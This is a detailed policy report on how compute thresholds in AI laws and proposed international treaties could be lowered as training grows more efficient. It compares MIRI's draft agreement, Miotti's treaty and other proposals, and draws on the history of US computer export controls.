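| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Legislature, with yearly advice from 2027 | Advice must aim at models at the frontier | In force |
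| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Legislature, with a yearly report from 2028 | None given | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Legislature, with a yearly report from 2029 | None given | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 | Government, by decree | Left to the government | In force |

In the United States, every provision that let an agency or official change a compute threshold has failed. Biden's order and SB 1047 both included a duty to revisit the threshold, and neither is in force. The three state laws that were enacted leave the decision to legislators, so no American official can now lower a compute threshold without new legislation. The update clauses did not necessarily cause these failures. Newsom did not mention SB 1047's yearly regulations when he vetoed the bill, and Trump revoked the whole of Biden's order.

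The compute threshold in Biden's executive order, 10^26 operations, has long outlasted the order itself. Biden meant it to apply only until the Commerce Secretary chose a better one. State lawmakers adopted the same number as a fixed definition and did not require anyone to replace it.

Only the EU's clause mentions better algorithms, and its definitions mostly support raising the threshold. The state reports could recommend a reduction, but they will arrive late. Suppose efficiency improves threefold a year and legislators want to cover any model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations in October 2023, when Biden signed his order. The threshold in California's first recommendations, due by January 2027, would have to be about 3 × 10^24. In New York's first report, a year later, it would have to be 10^24, and in Illinois's, in January 2029, about 3.4 × 10^23. Legislators who might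 accept a threefold cut every year would find it much harder to accept a nearly three-hundredfold cut at once.

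## Which pause and treaty proposals call for a cap that falls over time?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called for a falling cap in March 2023. Later that year Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, drafted a treaty based on the same reasoning, but its articles would only require states to review the cap every year. The campaign group PauseAI tied its limit partly to the capabilities of GPT-4, so the limit would cover smaller training runs as methods improve. A 2025 proposal for a conditional treaty would let government safety institutes set the cap. No government has adopted any of these proposals.

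### A ceiling that only moves down

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for TIME, Yudkowsky (2023) called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with a ceiling on the computing power anyone could use to train an AI system. Governments would "move it downward over the coming years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms". He was responding to an open letter that had asked for a six-month pause, which he considered far too short.

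He said that the cap should fall and why, but not where it should start, how fast it should fall or who should decide. Still, a government could not use his wording to justify raising the cap, so it leaves less room for dispute than Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act.

A fixed yearly cut would not suit the long moratorium he had in mind. He guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long as the 60-odd years researchers had spent getting AI to its present state. If a cap started at 10^24 FLOP and fell threefold a year for 30 years, it would end at about 5 × 10^9 FLOP, which a phone can do in under a second. Nobody has good reason to expect efficiency to improve that fast for that long, so somebody would have to keep measuring it and adjusting the cut.

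Yudkowsky would apply the cap to everyone, including governments and militaries. He might exempt AI trained only for biology, but not if that complicated matters. He also wanted governments to track every AI chip (GPU) sold and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. As the cap fell, a training run of a size that was previously legal could lead to an airstrike. States would therefore need to know exactly what the current limit was and who had set it, but he specified neither.

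### Why delay matters more for a cap

A developer can build a dangerous model without telling the regulator if a reporting threshold is too high, and without breaking the treaty if a cap is too high.

Suppose states ban training above 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 21 times as much. If efficiency improves threefold a year and nobody lowers the cap, a developer could legally train a model that matches GPT-4 after about 2.8 years.

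Lowering a cap too late is also harder to correct than lowering a reporting threshold too late, because a regulator can still ask about the models it missed, but states cannot undo a training run. If the developer has published the model's weights, copies will probably survive whatever the treaty requires.

But lowering a cap unnecessarily also does more harm than lowering a reporting threshold unnecessarily, because it stops people from building useful and harmless models instead of just adding paperwork. Governments will therefore want stronger evidence before they lower a cap, even though waiting for it is more dangerous.

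### Miotti's two thresholds

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes fourteen treaty articles. Under Article II, states would ban AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP. Developers of systems between the two thresholds would have to show that they were following safeguards, such as information security rules, risk assessments and outside audits.

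Both figures are low. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $700,000 and a run of 10^21 about $700. One A100 chip running at full speed could reach the Danger Threshold in 37 days. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts DeepSeek's R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so Miotti's ban would cover it.

A cap that starts low takes longer to permit something dangerous if left unchanged, but states can't lower it as far before it becomes unenforceable. If the Moratorium Threshold fell by a factor of three each year, it would reach an unchanged Danger Threshold after 6.3 years. The ban would then cover training runs that a single A100 could finish in five or six weeks.

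Article II covers possession and use as well as development, so each reduction would outlaw some models that developers had trained lawfully. If a company trained a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP in the treaty's first year and states then lowered the cap to 3.3 × 10^23, the company would have to stop using the model and delete it. In principle, this partly makes up for lowering the cap too late, because a model trained under a cap that was too high would not stay legal. But every owner of a lawful model would have a reason to oppose the next reduction, and Miotti included no transition period. MIRI's draft agreement, by contrast, lets people keep using models that existed before the agreement.

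Article II also bans human-level AI, superintelligence and other "highly dangerous" systems, however little compute they take, so they would be unlawful even if the cap were too high. But this ban is hard to enforce in time because nobody can test a model before it exists. Miotti defines human-level AI as matching human performance at "a wide variety of intellectual tasks", and a developer could keep disputing whether a model meets that definition long after training had finished. In practice, states would have to rely mainly on the compute cap.

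The definition of an operation creates a more basic problem. In Article I, Miotti defines FLOP as single-precision (32-bit) operations. Developers train most large models in 16-bit or shorter formats, which are faster and need less memory. Read literally, the definition excludes most of the operations in that training, so a developer could perform far more than 10^24 operations without reaching either threshold. Even if states lowered the thresholds every year, they would miss these training runs until they changed the definition.

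### A yearly review with no duty to lower

Miotti writes in his summary that the thresholds "will need to be lowered over time" because of better algorithms and other techniques, but the articles that would bind states contain no such requirement.

Under Article III, the parties would meet in Geneva one year after the treaty entered into force, and at least once a year after that, to review the Moratorium Threshold. They would recognise that both thresholds are imperfect and "will be updated over time", and that dangerous systems will need fewer computing resources. A state could cite this language to argue for a lower cap, but Article III requires the parties only to meet and review, so another state could accept the language and still vote against lowering the cap.

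Article III mentions new prompting techniques among the improvements that reduce the compute needed. Better prompts can make a finished model more capable without further training. A lower cap on new training runs would not limit such gains, but the ban on possession might if the model's training compute exceeded the new cap.

Article X provides for another conference in Geneva, also at least once a year, where the parties would "discuss possible changes" to both thresholds. Article III's agenda does not include the Danger Threshold, so Article X is more useful for changing it. But neither article requires the parties to change anything or contains a voting rule.

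Under Article VI, an international agency "would be responsible for adjusting" the numbers. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after a second state ratified it, but the agency would not exist yet. The parties promise only to negotiate in good faith to create it, and those negotiations could continue for years.

In the meantime, the parties could presumably change the cap themselves if they all agreed. Miotti wrote in Article II that the thresholds "will start at" 10^24 and 10^21, which suggests that later figures would not need a formal amendment. Without unanimity, the parties would probably have to amend the treaty, and the draft has no article on amendments. Under the general rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, so a state that refused would keep the cap of 10^24 while the others worked under a lower one.

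Under Miotti's draft treaty, states that want to lower the cap have to find the votes to do so. He could have let a majority change the cap for all parties, as some earlier treaties do with their own numbers. He could also have included a yearly reduction that would take effect unless the parties voted to stop it, so that states wanting to keep the old cap would have to find the votes.

Article XI partly gets around the problem by letting any state or group of states regulate systems below the thresholds. A few governments could agree on a lower cap among themselves without waiting for a decision in Geneva. But they would give up capabilities that their rivals could still build, and Miotti wrote the treaty partly to prevent that kind of competition.

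### Fixed numbers, capability tests and expert judgement

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review proposals made since 2023 and find that treaty proposals generally start with lower thresholds than national laws. They also report that thresholds in these proposals are commonly meant to be revised as algorithms improve, citing the yearly conference Miotti proposes as an example.

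The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, which Tolga Bilge drafted in 2023, has two limits on training compute. According to Scholefield and colleagues, only a joint international laboratory could develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody, including the laboratory, could develop one above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Both limits would need to fall as efficiency improves to keep the same capabilities out of reach. With efficiency improving threefold a year, a run at the upper limit after two years would produce a model that would have taken 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP at the start.

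Bilge and Miotti later wrote *A Narrow Path* (2024) with Dave Kasten and James Newport. It aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, so its compute cap would have to fall during that time unless efficiency stopped improving. They prefer training compute to parameter count as a measure because compute is easier to monitor. Scholefield and colleagues note that the four authors also seem interested in measuring the amount and quality of training data. This might detect models that a compute cap missed because better data had made them efficient to train. Heim and Koessler doubt that this is practical yet because there is no standard way to measure data quality.

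According to Scholefield and colleagues, PauseAI proposed a limit of 10^25 FLOP and also used parameter count and "capabilities that are expected to exceed GPT-4" as criteria. The capability test would lower the limit automatically, much like the performance clause in the early drafts of SB 1047. PauseAI admits that capabilities are hard to predict and that the test may be hard to enforce.

In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) asked for a pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", but by February 2025, PauseAI (2025) was asking for a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems". The change replaced a fixed point of comparison with one that depends on what other systems exist. In 2025, a developer with an efficient new model slightly better than GPT-4 could plausibly have said that it was far from the most powerful. The new wording is easier to defend politically, since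 many models were better than GPT-4 by then, but it is a poor basis for a limit that has to come down.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, gives the example of a much higher training cap, 10^27 FLOP, with a separate limit of 10^20 operations per second on running a model. The training cap is about twice the largest run in Epoch AI's published figures, so at first it would not prohibit any publicly known model. Its administrators would have to start lowering it early to hold capability fixed. The other proposals mostly don't limit the compute used to run a model. Such a limit matters because a developer who may not train a larger model can often get better results by letting a smaller one compute for longer.

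The conditional AI safety treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose does not specify an initial compute threshold. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold and decide how to calculate it. They could also add measures other than compute. The institutes would see efficiency gains early because they test new models.

The institutes' threshold would trigger audits but not an automatic ban. The Existential Risk Observatory, which published the proposal, describes it as a plan to pause AI when the institutes find its risks unacceptable. States would then have to make sure development stopped. If the institutes lowered the threshold too late, a dangerous model would go unaudited, and there would be no finding to justify pausing it. The consequences could be as serious as those of lowering a cap too late, but the institutes could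 still audit the model once they had lowered the threshold.

Scholefield and colleagues' proposal gives no voting rule for its network of institutes. It does not explain how institutes from rival countries would agree on one number if, for example, the American institute wanted 10^24 FLOP and its Chinese counterparts wanted 10^25. The proposal says the treaty needs both the United States and China to work, but in early 2025 China had no single national institute. Researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that shared the functions of one.

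Four of the proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | Starting limit | How the limit could fall | Who would decide | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (2023) | None given | Governments lower it as algorithms improve | Governments, by international agreement | No end date |
| Miotti (2023) | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, regulation above 10^21 | Yearly review, or adjustment by an agency | The parties, then the agency | Compelling evidence that the agency can build such systems safely |
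| PauseAI (2024) | 10^25 FLOP, or capabilities expected to exceed GPT-4 | The capability test covers smaller runs as methods improve | An international AI safety agency | Knowing how to build the systems safely and keep them under democratic control |
| Conditional treaty (2025) | None given | Safety institutes revise it | Safety institutes | Institutes satisfied that the model's risk is acceptable |

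### What it would take to lift a cap

To lower a cap, states need to know how much compute a given capability now takes, but to lift it they need to answer the much harder question of whether anyone can control the systems that the cap has kept developers from building.

Miotti gives both decisions to the same agency. Under Article VI, the agency may lift the Moratorium Threshold if it acquires "compelling evidence" that it can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. The agency would also do research on powerful systems, so it would be judging its own results. Under the draft's stricter preamble, states would wait until the international community is confident that it can control the technology and has put the necessary governance in place. Good laboratory results could meet the test in Article VI long before the one in the preamble is met.

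The conditional treaty depends on tests that do not yet work well enough to support such a decision. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. They suggest that institutes may also ask developers for safety cases, which set out structured evidence that the risks stay below a stated level. In the near future, an institute could more easily find grounds to pause a model than to declare it safe.

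Other proposals set no numerical threshold. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would prohibit development above an "unacceptable risk" threshold until adequate safety and control mechanisms became available, according to Scholefield and colleagues. A threshold defined by risk doesn't go out of date when training becomes more efficient, but it lacks the early warning and outside checks that a compute figure allows.

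### The case against exempting one laboratory

Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, proposed a global compute cap and a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes a version that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would support it collectively, impose a moratorium on everyone else and share the benefits. Scholefield and colleagues report that MAGIC would work above 10^24 FLOP, the same as Miotti's Moratorium Threshold.

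Miotti's draft treaty contains no exemption for MAGIC, and one online commenter hoped it would stay that way. The commenter argued that states would be adopting a cap because nobody knows how to build powerful AI systems safely, so it makes no difference who builds one that nobody can control. Countries would want to cross a cap that was clearly safe to cross for their own important projects, while a cap high enough that crossing it might be dangerous would pose the same danger for MAGIC. The commenter also thought that people could accept a rule with no exceptions, but not one that kept the technology for a single group.

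The political part of this argument is strong. A government that has given up its own large training runs will want to know who controls the exempt laboratory. Each reduction in the cap would widen the gap between what the laboratory is allowed to do and what everyone else is, and the members with the most influence over the laboratory could support reductions just to widen that gap.

The technical part is less convincing. States do not know exactly where the danger begins, so a cautious cap would be well below the level they feared. Training runs between the cap and that level would probably be safe, but nobody would want fifty competing companies to attempt them. One secure laboratory that was not racing anyone could attempt them more slowly and stop when something looked wrong. Bilge's treaty limits the joint laboratory to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP based on this reasoning. Somebody also has to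 produce the evidence for lifting the cap, which may require building larger models, though nobody has shown how much larger.

Efficiency gains are another reason to be cautious about exempting a laboratory from the cap. The laboratory would employ some of the world's best researchers, who would probably discover better training methods. If those methods leaked, developers elsewhere could build more capable models under the existing cap, and states would have to lower it sooner because of their own laboratory's research. Keeping the methods secret would make it harder for the other parties to judge how far the cap should fall. Scholefield and colleagues decided against an exemption for an international research institute in their treaty, and Yudkowsky had ruled out exemptions for anyone.

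## How would MIRI's draft agreement change its training limits?

Under the draft agreement that MIRI published in November 2025, one official could lower the training limits immediately. The cut would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. The authors do not expect to rely on a long series of cuts, because the agreement would also restrict research that makes training more efficient.

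Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out fifteen articles with a commentary on each. They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence until somebody knows how to do it safely, which they think could take decades. By superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They describe their numbers as best guesses that need further study.

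### The limits

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Declared in advance, with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |

Post-training here means further training of a finished model, including any training of a model that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues gave it a separate limit because 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of these models, so states can't stop people from using them, but states could stop anyone from improving them with a lot of extra computation.

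Scher and colleagues would count either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer could not lower the total by switching to a shorter number format. This rule is stricter than the one in Miotti's draft treaty, which covers only 32-bit operations.

The Coalition Technical Body, which would run the agreement from day to day, could also let particular activities, such as self-driving vehicles or medical technology, exceed 10^24 FLOP under its supervision. The United States or China could veto any such exemption, and the limit for other activities would not change.

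### Who can change a limit

Under MIRI's draft, the technical body could propose a new limit at any time, whereas Miotti's draft provides for a yearly review. The technical body's Director-General would answer to an Executive Council, which would start with the United States and China and could later admit other states.

In the ordinary procedure, the technical body proposes a new figure and either Council member can veto it. The draft is less clear about what happens if neither member responds. Under Article III, the technical body "proposes" changes and the Council needs consensus for any proactive decision, which suggests that both members must agree. But Articles IV and XIV let the technical body change the figures itself, subject to a veto, and MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, describes the procedure the same way. On that reading, the new limit stands if neither member responds,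 as it would in the EU once the Commission had adopted a delegated act. The draft sets no deadline for a veto.

Under the emergency procedure, the Director-General can immediately change a training limit, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research if "inaction poses a security risk". The change ends after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and either of its two members can refuse approval.

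If members say nothing, an emergency cut to the training limits expires, but an ordinary cut may stand. A careful Director-General would start both procedures on the same day, so that a member who opposed the cut would have to veto it openly instead of waiting for it to expire.

The draft does not say whether the Director-General could issue the same cut again on day 31. A member could probably veto the second attempt immediately, because each member can veto the technical body's decisions. It might even be able to veto the original cut before the thirty days were up. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that rapid decisions "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member", but they do not say when a member could cast that veto.

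MIRI presents the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits, but the same rule makes it hard to keep a tighter limit in place. The draft could have treated tightening and loosening differently, for example by keeping an emergency cut in force until both members agreed to reverse it. But a mistaken cut could then last for years because one member found it convenient.

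None of these changes would require a formal amendment. The other parties could not vote on them, though they would attend a review conference every three years.

### What happens if one member refuses

Suppose a university group in 2028 stumbles on a training method that needs 7.2 times less compute. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the Transformer brought a gain of that size, worth about two years of ordinary progress. The group reports its discovery through the secure channel that Article IX requires each state to set up for such accidents, and the Director-General divides every limit by 7.2:

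| Limit | Before the cut | During the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training | 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| Ban on post-training | 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^22 |
| Declaration and approval | 10^22 | 1.4 × 10^21 |

An American company had been planning a run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP. With the new method, the resulting model would match one that previously took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so the company has good reason to want the old limit back. On day 30, China votes to keep the cut but the United States refuses, so the original limits return.

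The company still can't start training, because a run of that size needs written approval from both countries' inspectors, and the Chinese inspector can withhold it. The new method also wouldn't be on the list of permitted techniques. China could therefore get much the same result as the cut by refusing runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP one at a time. Either member could do this if the other vetoed a lower limit.

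Below 10^22 FLOP, China has no such power. A developer who obtained the method could use just under that amount to train a model that would previously have required about 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The research restrictions might forbid this, but no inspector would be there to detect it. After one discovery of this size, the model would still be far below what 10^24 FLOP used to produce. After three, it would match what used to require 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The American refusal therefore matters most for the lowest of the three limits, even though the dispute was about the highest.

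The emergency power suits sudden discoveries better than gradual progress. At a threefold improvement each year, efficiency rises by only about 9 per cent in thirty days, which the ordinary procedure can handle. But according to the paper, a monitored facility with 1,000 H100s, NVIDIA's successor to the A100, could complete a large run of 10^24 operations in under twelve days. A thirty-day cut would at least give the two governments time to talk before anyone completed such a run.

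### Why the authors would restrict research

If nobody restricted research and efficiency improved threefold a year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP within ten years to keep the same capabilities out of reach. If restrictions slowed the improvement to 1.2-fold a year, a hypothetical rate, the limit would have to fall only to 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues propose restricting research largely because, they argue, verification could work for only a few years of normal progress before ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. They also worry that leaps like the Transformer might come with little warning, and that entirely different ways of building AI might need so little computation that no training limit would help.

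Article VIII restricts work that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or "dramatically reduce" the computation needed to train it. It also restricts methods for training across scattered sites, alternatives to machine learning, and the design of better AI chips. The technical body would classify this research as either banned or controlled, and states would have to monitor the controlled research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

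To check compliance, the two governments could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this plausible. They concede that a few people exploring a new kind of AI on common hardware would be much harder to find.

The list of permitted techniques would help enforce the research ban by detecting attempts to use the results of banned research. Inspectors would read the training code for every run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and allow only techniques on the list. According to MIRI, developers could use algorithms that existed before the agreement, but a newer one would be a sign that somebody had broken the research rules.

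The technical body can also add techniques to the list, which can have the same effect as raising a limit. If it approved a method that tripled efficiency, training under the 10^24 limit could achieve what had previously required 3 × 10^24. States that watched the limit closely but not the list could end up with a much weaker agreement.

The words "dramatically reduce" also leave a gap. Twelve separate improvements of 10 per cent each multiply to a factor of 3.1, roughly a normal year's progress, but none is dramatic on its own. According to the commentary, the ban must cover *all* research that might make training more efficient, which is much broader than the article itself. The list would keep these small improvements out of runs above 10^22 FLOP, but not out of smaller ones. One author admitted in an online discussion that the team did not yet have good answers about the details of Article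 VIII.

### Evidence from monitored runs

Regulators elsewhere see little of the training that happens below their thresholds. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would address this by requiring monitoring of training runs that use as little as a hundredth of the banned amount of compute.

Before such a run, the developer gives the technical body its code, supervised access to its data and an estimate of the compute. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and after it is finished. Under Article XIII it can then test the model, and the results help it decide whether to change the limits.

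For example, the technical body might find that a model trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2030 performs as well as one trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP in 2028. Efficiency would have improved threefold in two years despite the restrictions, and the body would have a case for cutting the limit to a third of its current level. It could also test old models with new prompting methods.

These tests would probably underestimate progress. Monitored developers are allowed to use only listed techniques, so their models would mostly reflect better data and better use of known methods. The tests would miss secret methods used on hidden chips. The technical body would have to learn about these from intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and researchers who report their own discoveries.

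Monitoring could also lead to action sooner than setting a new limit would. If a run shows worrying capabilities, the technical body can pause it, or a whole class of similar runs, until it considers them safe. The article sets no thirty-day limit on a pause, although a Council member could presumably veto the pause.

### Why the limits start so low

The starting limit of 10^24 FLOP is below the compute used to train some good models of 2025. MIRI gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI set the limit this low mainly because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake. MIRI acknowledges that 10^24 is still a gamble.

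MIRI also allowed for the agreement taking effect one to two years after it was written, while training methods kept improving. If efficiency tripled each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP in late 2026 would match a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP using the methods of late 2025. By late 2027, it would match one of 9 × 10^24. A limit that looked very strict on publication would therefore permit a model better than gpt-oss-120B by the end of the two years.

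If efficiency improves sixtyfold a year, as MIRI has estimated elsewhere, the equivalent after one year would be 6 × 10^25, nearly three times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. That rate may well be too high, but if it is even roughly right, the allowance for delay was far too small. No government had adopted the agreement by December 2026, so negotiators starting now would have to set the limit lower to keep the same margin.

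The limits also have to fit the number of chips people may keep without monitoring, which the authors set at the equivalent of 16 H100s. Those cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second in an 8-bit format, and the authors assume that training uses half of that capacity. The time to reach 10^22 operations is then

10^22 ÷ (16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5) ≈ 630,000 seconds,

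or 7.3 days. Reaching 10^24 takes a hundred times as long, about two years. Somebody with an unmonitored cluster could thus reach the level that requires approval in a week, but would need to run the machines for two years to exceed the ban, and others might notice.

States would find it hard to enforce even this. Article V gives them 120 days to gather larger clusters into monitored facilities, but according to an appendix, they are expected to take until the second year to register the smallest ones. A secret run that began on the first day might be nearly finished by then.

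An emergency cut would make the problem worse. After the 7.2-fold cut described above, the same 16 chips would reach the new training-compute ban threshold in about 101 days instead of two years. To restore the original delay, the Director-General would also have to reduce the permitted cluster to two chips, and MIRI's paper already expresses doubt that states can reliably find clusters of 16.

### How the proposal has changed

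Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book in September 2025, and its website carries an earlier version of the agreement, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The limits and the thirty-day emergency power are the same, but other parts differ:

| | Treaty published with the book | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Extending an emergency cut | Majority of a 15-member council, if there is no consensus after 24 hours | Approval by the United States and China |
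| Runs from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, though it can extend the period | Written approval from both countries' inspectors |
| Permitted techniques | No list | Only those on the list |
| Restricted research on training methods | Anything that improves capability or efficiency | Significant steps towards superintelligence, or dramatic savings in compute |

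Under the book's treaty, the American refusal in the example would not have ended the cut. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto, so eight of fifteen votes would be enough, or fewer if some members were absent.

Scher and colleagues say they limited the number of parties needed to modify the agreement so that it would be more flexible. Two governments can agree more easily than fifteen, but either can still block a change. The stronger argument for the smaller council is that neither the United States nor China would be likely to obey a majority that outvoted it on national security. The November draft also gives both governments all the information the technical body collects, whereas under the book's treaty the agency would keep details of declared runs to itself unless it found a violation.

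One sentence in the commentary to the November draft still describes runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP as needing "reporting but not approval", which contradicts Article IV. The May 2026 summary confirms that both inspectors must approve. It keeps all three limits at their original values and does not mention the list of permitted techniques, though MIRI says the summary omits a lot of detail for brevity.

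### Objections and replies

One commenter on MIRI's explanation of the limits warned that they might meet resistance because they are far below the EU and California thresholds. But the commenter also thought that recent retreats from AI regulation could increase support for a stricter halt if people lost confidence in regulators. The commenter believed that lawmakers had chosen the existing thresholds for political feasibility rather than on the basis of safety analysis. One author agreed, and hoped that MIRI's work would help current regulators as well as future negotiators. The limits would be politically difficult to adopt because states would be banning models that most current laws do not require developers to report.

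Another critic considered the 16-chip limit too strict. He calculated that such a cluster would need 1,981 years to match the largest known training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and proposed allowing 64 chips, which would still need about 50 years if algorithms became ten times as efficient. An author replied that 8-bit training would roughly halve the time, and that a tenfold improvement was too small an allowance for 50 years. The reply is convincing, because if efficiency triples each year, developers would use up a tenfold allowance in about two years. The critic's proposal therefore works only if the research restrictions are very effective.

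A harder objection, from one commenter, is that someone might be able to build superintelligence with only 10^20 FLOP, which he put at 27 hours on a single H100. Nobody could enforce a limit that low, so he wanted a plan that didn't depend on enforcing one. The draft's only real answer is its research restrictions, since preventing such a run means keeping anyone from discovering how to do it.

Critics also object to the restrictions themselves. One argued that they would slow research on making AI safe, which benefits from experiments on capable models, and that the agreement had no good plan for ending the halt. A supporter replied that researchers could ask the international body for more compute, and that the body could relax the rules once someone made a credible case for safety. The draft allows exemptions for safety evaluations, and the Council could raise the limits by the same procedure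 it would use to lower them. But Scher and colleagues do not say what evidence would justify raising them, and the United States and China would have to agree to any increase too.

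## What happened when earlier numerical limits could be changed by a set procedure?

Governments have used powers to change numerical limits both to loosen them and to tighten them. American presidents raised the limit on computer exports seven times between 1993 and 2002, by a factor of nearly a thousand in total. The countries in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, have repeatedly tightened its limits.

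### American limits on computer exports

In the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to sell the fastest computers to certain countries, because buyers could use them to design nuclear weapons and other arms. The Commerce Department rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. MTOPS measures speed, unlike AI thresholds, which count the total operations used in training. A new desktop computer in 2001 ran at 2,000 to 6,000 MTOPS.

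From 1996 officials sorted countries into four tiers of increasing concern. Most of the argument was about tier 3, which included China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2003), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, trace how the limit rose:

| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers in tier 3 |
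| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 for all buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 for all buyers in tier 3 |

Until August 2000, military buyers in tier 3 faced a lower limit than civilian ones.

A common rule of thumb for those years is that chips doubled in speed every 18 months. At that rate, a limit of 195 MTOPS in 1992 would have risen to about 20,000 in 2002, roughly a tenth of the actual limit. The comparison is crude, because machines with many processors improved faster than single chips, but it suggests that the presidents raised the limit faster than hardware improved.

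### What Congress asked for before each change

The one clear tightening in this period came in November 1997, when Congress passed the National Defense Authorization Act for 1998, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*. Exporters now had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, even if the buyer was a civilian. The Secretaries of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State and the director of the arms control agency then had ten days to object. If any of them did, the exporter needed a licence.

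The President could set a new level for these notices, but first had to send Congress a report that covered three matters:

- how far computers between the old level and the new one were available from other countries;
- all the militarily significant uses of computers at the new level;
- how those uses would affect national security.

The new level could take effect only after a waiting period. The period was originally six months, but Congress shortened it to 60 days in October 2000. Under the shorter period, an increase that President Bush announced on 2 January 2002 took effect on 5 March.

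The wait did not apply to the separate licence level. In August 2000 President Clinton raised that level to 28,000 MTOPS immediately, but the notice level stayed at 12,500 MTOPS until February 2001. For those six months, a company selling a 20,000 MTOPS machine to China had to give notice but needed a licence only if somebody objected.

The Act did not specify whether the level should go up or down. It imposed the same waiting period for increases and decreases, so a president could not have used this power to tighten the limit quickly. Congress had time to read the report but no vote on the change. To stop an increase, it would have had to pass a new law, which the President could veto. In the EU, by contrast, either the Parliament or the Council can stop a delegated act by objecting to it.

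### Why the limit kept rising

In July 1999, Clinton raised the export limits on computers, although he told Congress that computers at every level had military uses. *Export Controls* (1999), by the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, reports that he did so because the machines he released were "so widely available that they are uncontrollable".

Officials took the new limits from products that companies were about to sell. The limit of 12,300 MTOPS was the expected speed of a computer with eight Intel processors, due in mid-2000. The later limit of 190,000 matched the speed of a server with 32 Intel Itanium processors. An industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, had asked for that increase in an August 2001 letter. Defense Department officials told auditors that they had based the level on the market and on what they thought they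 could control, not on what the machines could do for a foreign military.

GAO found that Clinton had skipped the question about national security and written about the economic importance of the computer industry instead. He also had not defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", so GAO could not check whether the new limits followed from the evidence. He cited German and Japanese suppliers as foreign competition, but both countries had export controls of their own.

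Later reports to Congress had similar gaps. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) judged the reasons for both of that year's increases inadequate, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) did the same for the increase to 85,000. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) made the strongest criticisms, about the increase to 190,000. Bush had named ten companies that would be producing 32-processor Itanium servers by early 2002. The auditors contacted all ten, and only Unisys was making one. The Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign supply because, its officials said, industry had made its case informally.

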